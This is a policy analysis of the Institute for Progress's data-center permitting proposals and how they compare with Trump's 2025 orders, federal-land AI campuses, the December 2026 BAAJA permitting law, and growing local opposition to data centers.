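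IFP also cited *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* as a sign that courts may limit remedies for NEPA violations when national security is involved. The Supreme Court's 1981 ruling was about disclosure rather than remedies. The Navy had built weapons storage in Hawaii that could hold nuclear arms, and opponents wanted an environmental impact statement on the risks of storing them there. The court ruled that the Navy did not have to publish one because its plans for nuclear weapons were classified. If the Navy did plan to store them, it still had to consider the environmental effects internally, but judges could not check whether it had without exposing the secret.

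That reasoning does not fit a commercial data center well. Parts of its security design could be secret, but the gas plant, the water use and the building are not, and the Energy Department announces such projects in press releases. *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) would have been a better case for IFP to cite. The Supreme Court lifted a lower court's limits on Navy sonar training, even though the Navy had not finished an impact statement, because the public interest in military readiness outweighed the harm. But that case also concerned the military's own operations, and a judge might give less weight to a private company's construction schedule.

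In April 2025, the White House Council on Environmental Quality removed all its NEPA regulations, including two that IFP cited. One allowed a different form of review in emergencies, and the other protected classified information. Agencies now have to look for similar powers in their own procedures. The emergency rule was already a poor fit for a 5 GW cluster, which takes years to build, because it covered only what was needed to control an emergency's immediate effects.

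### What the government adopted

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which revoked Biden's order. The administration published its AI Action Plan the same day, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Together, the order and the plan included about half of IFP's agenda.

| IFP's proposal | The July 2025 order and plan |
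|---|---|
| A data center czar | Not adopted: the order divides the work among several departments and White House offices |
| A review of federal land and assets | Largely adopted: agencies must identify sites and offer them to developers |
| Defense Production Act for permits and equipment | Not adopted: the plan suggests Title III only for new manufacturing technology |
| New categorical exclusions | Adopted as an instruction to agencies |
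| Security as a condition of help | Not adopted for private AI companies |

In some ways Trump went further than IFP had asked. The order presumes that federal funding does not trigger NEPA if it covers less than half of a project's cost. The government could therefore make a smaller loan to the reactor developer early without a new exclusion, though the reactor would still need its license and the review that comes with it. The order also directs the Environmental Protection Agency to develop or change rules under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act to speed up permits.

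The order does not create zones. Any AI data center that adds more than 100 MW of demand, a fiftieth of IFP's minimum, can qualify. The order's definition of eligible power equipment names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal but not solar or wind. By contrast, the Institute for Progress (2025) had already added sunny areas suited to solar power to its list of places for zones, in comments it sent to the government in March.

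The Action Plan does not include the proposal's security condition. Its "security guardrails" are meant to keep foreign adversaries' hardware and software out of American data centers and the power and telecommunications networks that support them. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* reads them the same way and welcomes them. The guardrails could make sabotage harder, but they do not require companies to protect their model weights. The plan also calls for data centers that can withstand the most capable state attackers, but these are for military and intelligence use. For private developers, it recommends only that agencies work with them on security.

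The administration kept to this voluntary approach in June 2026, when Trump signed another order on AI and security. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order directs agencies to protect government systems and work with companies on AI security. The law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* that the order disclaims any power to license AI models. Individual leases of federal land could still contain security terms, but the government has less to offer companies in exchange because it has already promised faster permits to every large data center without asking for anything in return.

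### Influence or resemblance

The adopted measures resemble IFP's proposals, but the evidence does not show that they came from IFP. In its March 2025 comments, IFP proposed the zones directly to the officials writing the Action Plan. IFP stated that the government could reuse the comments without attribution, as all respondents were asked to do, so the lack of credit to IFP in the plan proves little either way. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology writes in *Trump's Plan for AI* that the Action Plan incorporates many recommendations from more than 10,000 responses. Other respondents could easily have suggested categorical exclusions or the use of federal land.

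The use of federal land also traces more clearly to Biden's order. The Energy Department published a list of 16 possible sites in April 2025, while that order was still in force. The July documents contain neither of the ideas most particular to IFP, which were using the Defense Production Act to speed up data centers and making strong security a condition of government help. The closest match on security is IFP's suggestion of a very secure pilot data center, which resembles the plan's proposal for military and intelligence sites.

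### Data centers on federal land

One project on federal land is at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government used to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a 1.8 GW data center campus with 2 GW of new gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The investment firm Brookfield will develop the campus, the power company NextEra will build the plant, and private investors will pay more than $100 billion. The announcement mentions no security commitments, although a press release might leave them out.

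The department asked for offers in November 2025, chose the developers by July 2026 and expects construction to finish in 2031. That is more than three years after the date in Biden's order, although parts of the campus may open earlier. The schedule is long even though Paducah had land, water and transmission capacity, and the administration was eager to build. The campus is also just over a third of the 5 GW minimum size for a special compute zone.

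In March 2026 the department announced a similar but far larger project at its old enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, according to *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. SoftBank's energy company SB Energy and the utility AEP plan a data center campus of about 10 GW there, twice IFP's minimum for a zone, with more than 9 GW of gas generation. In July the department chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina for a project that would have 2 GW of its own generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the department promoted two sites in October 2025 but is not accepting the proposals it asked for, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in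 Oak Ridge*.

### Environmental and local safeguards

One objection to the zones is that they would let the federal government override rules that protect nature and give local people a say. IFP replies that NEPA only sets a procedure, and that a project with a categorical exclusion must still obey laws such as the Clean Water Act. Stapp and Potter had made the same distinction between procedural and substantive laws in Asterisk.

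The reply is right about the exclusions but not about everything IFP proposed. Fist and Datta also suggested a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act, which would let projects go ahead whatever their effect on a species. That act limits harm to species, so the exemption would remove more than procedure. Neither the zones nor Trump's order includes anything like the carbon price and stricter air-quality limits that Stapp and Potter had offered in exchange for lighter procedure.

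Local control is a harder problem, since Fist and Datta recommended federal land partly because "local control is limited" there. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, lists overcoming local opposition among the administration's aims. States keep some authority. For example, Kentucky's utility regulator must approve the power agreement for Paducah. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers* that developers must still meet state air and water requirements and get local siting approval. The Defense Production Act might have removed some of these checks if courts had accepted IFP's reading of it.

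### Does faster building make AI more dangerous?

The other objection is that adding computing power faster will produce more capable AI before anyone knows how to control it. IFP's own writing supports this premise. In his version of the proposal, Fist warns of AI that could carry out large-scale hacking and speed up weapons design. In its March 2025 comments, IFP says that AI's capabilities have advanced hugely without equivalent progress in making models reliable, secure or understandable. A government that accepts this could reasonably want to slow down the largest clusters instead of helping companies build them.

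IFP answers that the clusters will be built somewhere, and that the United States can oversee and protect them better at home. Fist and Datta had in mind the Gulf states, which offered cheap energy and large sums of money. American intelligence agencies can defend a site in Kentucky more easily than one in Abu Dhabi, and American officials have more power to inspect it. In addition to building at home, IFP asked for federal research on understanding AI models and securing chips.

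This is a good argument for building a cluster in the United States instead of the Gulf. It is much weaker for clusters that companies would otherwise have built later or not at all, and the purpose of the zones is to speed up construction. The risk that companies would build abroad has also turned out smaller than IFP feared, since the largest planned sites are in the United States even without special compute zones.

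The answer also depends on the government using its access. Biden's order would have required operators on federal land to cooperate in testing their models for national security risks, but Trump revoked it. The July order offered faster permits without giving the government any new means of oversight in exchange, so this objection applies more strongly to the version the government adopted than to the one IFP proposed. Stapp's general position is compatible with either view of the zones, since the mission he and Watney set for IFP includes both faster progress and humanity's safety, and building data centers faster could serve progress at the expense of safety.

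## Permitting reform in Congress and local opposition to data centers, 2025 to December 2026

The executive orders of 2025 could speed up permits only as far as existing law allowed, but the Supreme Court and Congress then changed the law. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), the kind of broad permitting law that the Institute for Progress (IFP) had sought since 2022. By then data centers had become unpopular in much of the country, and their opponents were mostly using local powers that BAAJA does not change.

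### How NEPA changed in 2025

In February 2025 the White House announced the repeal of its NEPA regulations, effective in April, which left each agency with its own procedures. *The New NEPA* (2025), a presentation by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, shows how they differ. For example, Interior Department officials can consider "trends and planned actions" in the area around a project, while the Army's and the Transportation Department's procedures do not mention them. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, complained of "an inefficient patchwork of divergent rules". *Federal Energy Priorities Reset the Rules for US Permitting* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that agencies increasingly act through memos and guidance, which a later administration can change just as quickly.

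In May 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that NEPA does not require an agency to study the effects of separate projects, and that judges owe "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about what to study. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah. An appeals court had canceled the federal approval because the rail regulator had not fully studied the oil drilling at one end of the journey and the refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and added that a flaw in an impact statement does not always justify canceling the permit.

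If IFP is right that agencies pad their reviews because they fear judges, this ruling should do more to shorten reviews than any page limit. But agencies were already winning most appeals, and the ruling does not shorten lawsuits. Agency lawyers may also wait several years to see how lower courts apply it before they recommend shorter reviews.

Congress amended NEPA again in 2025, according to Power Magazine. Under the amendment, a developer who pays 125 percent of the expected cost of a review is entitled to an environmental impact statement within a year or an environmental assessment within six months.

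### From the SPEED Act to BAAJA

On December 18, 2025, the House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196. The bill would have narrowed NEPA reviews, given opponents 150 days to sue and made it harder for judges to cancel permits. Nearly a dozen Democrats voted for it, but it stalled in the Senate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Permitting reform stalled in the Senate*. Four days after the House vote, the Interior Department halted five offshore wind projects already under construction. Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the leading Democrats in the Senate talks, suspended negotiations because they saw little use in faster permits if the president could stop projects that already had them.

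The talks resumed, and on September 30, 2026, Whitehouse and Heinrich released the 417-page BAAJA with two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Mike Lee of Utah. Oregon's two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, briefly held up the bill to try to keep data centers off public land, according to *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*, which Groetzinger (2026) wrote for the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group. The Senate passed the bill on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1.

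Trump signed the permitting bill at the Interior Department two days later. Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, expects him and the Democrats who supported the bill to disagree about its purpose. Whitehouse wants more renewable energy, which Trump has not been keen to support, and Trump's agencies will carry out the law.

### What the law does

*How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), an Institute for Progress guide by Aidan Mackenzie, divides the bill into 12 topics, five of which matter most for the power that AI needs.

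- **Scope of review.** The law limits what agencies must study under NEPA and under the National Historic Preservation Act, which covers effects on historic sites. It also writes public comment into NEPA itself.
- **Lawsuits.** Opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) gives the old limit as five years, but the general limit for suits against the federal government is six.
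- **Permits already granted.** A new administration will find it much harder to undo a permit that an earlier one lawfully issued. Agencies also face firm deadlines for their decisions.
- **Transmission.** Utilities and grid operators must plan and build a much larger grid, including lines between regions. The federal government gets "backstop" authority, which allows it to approve the route of a major line when state approval fails.
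- **Gas pipelines.** States lose some of their power under the Clean Water Act to block pipelines that cross rivers or wetlands. Permits under that act will last ten years instead of five.

The transmission rules narrow the gap between power lines and gas pipelines that IFP criticized in 2022. The new authority over power lines is still weaker than the existing authority over pipelines, according to Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026).

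Protection for existing permits would have helped the offshore wind farms in 2025, but it will equally protect what the Trump administration approves before it leaves office. Lavelle (2026), in *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight*, reports that opponents fear this protection will lock in the administration's decisions on federal land.

### What IFP had asked for

IFP campaigned openly for the bill. Besides Mackenzie's guide, it published an analysis of the bill's effects on housing. Three days before the House vote, Stapp (2026) argued for the bill in *It's now or never for permitting reform in Congress*, a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog. Smith wrote in his introduction that IFP had been "at the forefront of promoting and explaining" the bill. That is good evidence of advocacy, but it does not show which clauses, if any, came from IFP.

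| What IFP or Stapp had proposed | What BAAJA does |
|---|---|
| A time limit on injunctions under NEPA | Sets a 150-day limit for filing lawsuits, with other limits on court review |
| A federal requirement that neighboring regions be able to exchange power | Requires planning for lines between regions, with federal backstop authority |
| Lighter rules for geothermal exploration | Streamlines geothermal regulation |
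| A carbon price and stricter limits on fine particles | Nothing comparable among the 12 topics |
| Faster power for AI companies in return for strong security | Nothing comparable among the 12 topics |

The overall bargain closely resembles the one IFP outlined in 2023, but the difference in the first row matters. With a filing deadline, investors learn within five months whether a lawsuit is coming, whereas under IFP's original proposal they would have known when a lawsuit could no longer stop construction. Opponents of a large power line usually organize long before the agency approves it, so they can meet a 150-day deadline, and the case may then last for years. The law's other limits on the courts will therefore probably do more than the deadline to break the doom loop.

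Stapp's post, like his 2022 essay, is mainly about clean energy. He wrote that the new transmission authority would connect solar and geothermal plants and power electric vehicles and heat pumps. He also reported that opponents sued over 64 percent of the solar projects that needed an environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018, and that 32 percent of those projects never went ahead. Both rates were higher than for fossil fuel projects. These figures apply to very large solar plants, particularly on federal land, because most solar farms stand on private land and never need an impact statement. Developers may also cancel projects for lack of money or a customer, not only because of a lawsuit.

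He also wrote that the bill would limit lawsuits while "maintaining all of the substantive environmental protections that exist today". That description fits the changes to NEPA but not BAAJA as a whole, which also narrows the federal permits that protect wetlands, reduces the states' power to block pipelines over water quality, and lets states take over reviews under the Endangered Species Act. The legal limits on pollution may stay the same, but fewer projects will have to show a regulator that they meet them.

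### The critics

Environmental groups made data centers their main argument against the bill. Earthjustice, which brings environmental lawsuits, warned that the bill would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout". In Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill's Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026), a coalition of community, labor and environmental organizations called it a "back-door deal". The argument was partly tactical. According to Heatmap, a leaked transcript shows that within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers. Earthjustice also said it strongly supported the bill's transmission section, which would help data centers too.

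Supporters replied that the bill would reduce emissions. Heatmap's *New Modeling Finds Permitting Bill Would Likely Cut Emissions* (2026) reports an analysis by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, which found that emissions would not rise even in the worst case. BloombergNEF estimates that emissions from American power generation would be about 10 percent higher than in 2025 if developers completed every gas plant now planned for a data center site. Both findings can be true, because Rhodium compares emissions with and without the law, while BloombergNEF counts plants that developers announced before the law existed. The law could keep emissions below what they would have been without it, even as total emissions rise.

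The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) also opposed the bill. Stapp replied to NRDC and the Sierra Club that union workers, who have "the most to gain from a return to building", strongly supported it. Union support helps explain how the bill won Democratic votes, but it doesn't resolve an environmental objection, since a project can employ union members and still damage a wetland.

The Center for Progressive Reform, a network of legal scholars, objected to the loss of public influence. Gumm (2026), in *From Data Centers to Silencing Community Voices*, presented a letter in which more than 120 legal scholars told House leaders to amend the bill significantly or vote it down. Supporters called such attacks misleading, and Lowman (2026), in *The Left is Misrepresenting the Permitting Reform Bill*, argued that they put a major climate and affordability law at risk. Supporters can also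 point out that BAAJA guarantees public comment by statute, which is a safer basis than regulations that the White House repealed in a few weeks. But the scholars have a point, because the bill weakens the threat of a lawsuit, and an agency has more reason to take a comment seriously if its author can later take the agency to court.

Agencies' lack of staff is a more practical problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need a U.S. Permitting Corps* argues for a dedicated federal workforce, describing permitting as skilled, data-heavy work that often crosses agencies and that software and AI are now changing. Supporters of BAAJA answer that it reduces the work, because agencies will have less to study and states can take on some endangered species reviews. That may be true in a few years, but at first the same employees will have to learn new rules, write new procedures and meet tighter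 deadlines all at once.

### Who pays for the grid

A large data center may need new substations and power lines. Utilities often recover that cost from all their customers, who can end up paying for unused equipment if the data center is never finished. BAAJA makes the developer pay for the upgrades in advance. States and utilities may set stricter rules, such as auctioning spare grid capacity to data centers and using the money to cut household bills. Large computing facilities must also report their energy use to the federal government. Heatmap calls these the toughest federal electricity rules ever imposed on any type of energy user.

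IFP's clearest answer to the anger over electricity bills is in its guide, where it accepts that data centers can raise other customers' costs and describes the remedy as making data centers "pay for every cost they create". Stapp argues more broadly that bills are high partly because slow permitting keeps new supply from being built.

Rhodium estimates that the rules could double data centers' energy costs and raise the total cost of a project by 10 percent. Companies in a hurry would probably accept that. Using Asterisk's figure of $30 billion for a 1 GW data center, 10 percent is $3 billion. The Carnegie Endowment's estimate of the cost of delay, scaled up to the same size, is about $5 billion a year:

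$3 billion ÷ $5 billion per year = 0.6 years, or about 7 months

A company would therefore be better off if the grid could supply its data center at least seven months sooner than an on-site gas plant. The real threshold is probably lower, because the gas plant costs billions of dollars too. But the grid is now usually slower, and new lines will take years even under BAAJA. Heatmap counts at least 150 GW of on-site gas plants. Developers have not started building most of them, so they could still switch to the grid, but the law does not require it.

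### Are federal permits what stops data centers?

Permitting reform in Congress would do little to get the data center buildings themselves approved. The great majority stand on private land, where the developer needs zoning and other approvals from a town, county or state. According to Heatmap, most projects that fail do so because they cannot get one of these approvals. Heatmap counts more than 100 projects, worth over $260 billion, that developers canceled in 2026 after local pushback.

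*Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) cites a separate count by Data Center Watch, which found at least 106 projects worth $198 billion blocked or delayed in the first half of the year. The two counts cover different periods, and the second includes projects that may still go ahead. Opposition may not have been the only cause in either count, since a developer who has lost a customer or cannot get power may also give up when the neighbors object. Heatmap counts more than 2,800 data centers in development, so 100 cancellations equal about 4 percent of them.

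The politics have nevertheless moved quickly against data centers. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures about data centers on November 3, 2026, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. At least 17 of the measures that passed were total bans. Places that hold such votes probably already have strong opposition, so the results overstate hostility nationwide. But in a September Pew Research Center survey, about three in five Americans said they would not want a new data center in their community.

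*How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) describes the first statewide moratorium, which New York's governor ordered on July 14. It pauses permits for up to a year for data centers that draw 50 MW or more. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, though governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow New York (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that only 11 percent of 473 recent state bills offered data centers new or larger incentives, down from 32 percent of an earlier group of 308. New Democratic governors in at least nine states campaigned on pauses or restrictions. Some leading House Democrats, including Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, want a national moratorium (Planetizen, *Some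 incoming, leading US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

BAAJA does not override local zoning or prevent any of these moratoria. It affects AI through the power supply, since long transmission lines and gas pipelines are much more likely than data centers to need federal permits. Stapp's premise that American rules make electricity slow to build is therefore better supported than the broader claim that federal permitting holds back data centers.

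### Federal land as a way around local refusal

Federal land could give developers a way around local governments. Boulder City, Nevada, blocked a data center in the summer of 2026, and the Bureau of Land Management then moved to let the developer build on a federal parcel next to the town. In McCracken County, Kentucky, local officials supported a data center on federal land but lost the leverage to negotiate strong community benefits. Democrats on a House committee warned that BAAJA would speed up such projects and "severely limit public input", according to Common Dreams' *Key House Committee Democrats Urge No Vote on 'Fatally Flawed' Permitting Reform* (2026).

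So far, under 1 percent of proposed data centers are planned for federal land, and conservation groups have found only 17 applications for land run by the Bureau of Land Management. These counts understate the scale of the projects because the Energy Department's sites are so large. The Portsmouth campus alone would draw as much power as a hundred 100 MW data centers. Cost is a stronger reason than the counts to expect few projects on federal land. Heatmap cites a RAND review which found that, at many federal sites, power and other infrastructure could cost as much as the data center itself.

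### Answering local opposition

IFP's remedy for electricity bills addresses only one of the objections to data centers. Residents also complain about noise, heat, water use and secret agreements between developers and local officials, and BAAJA does little about these beyond offering local authorities technical help in assessing proposals. Neither local zoning nor moratoria is among the 12 topics in IFP's guide. The guide's approach would not transfer easily to them, because IFP has mainly targeted lawsuits over procedure, while a town that votes for a ban is making a substantive decision about what it wants.

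Developers have started to respond to local opposition. Amazon has stopped circulating non-disclosure agreements about its construction projects. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, told Liu and colleagues that communities now have an "effective social veto", and he expects companies to offer more in return for consent, such as paved roads, a new school or improvements to a hospital. A school would cost far less than the billions of dollars a company can lose for each year of delay.
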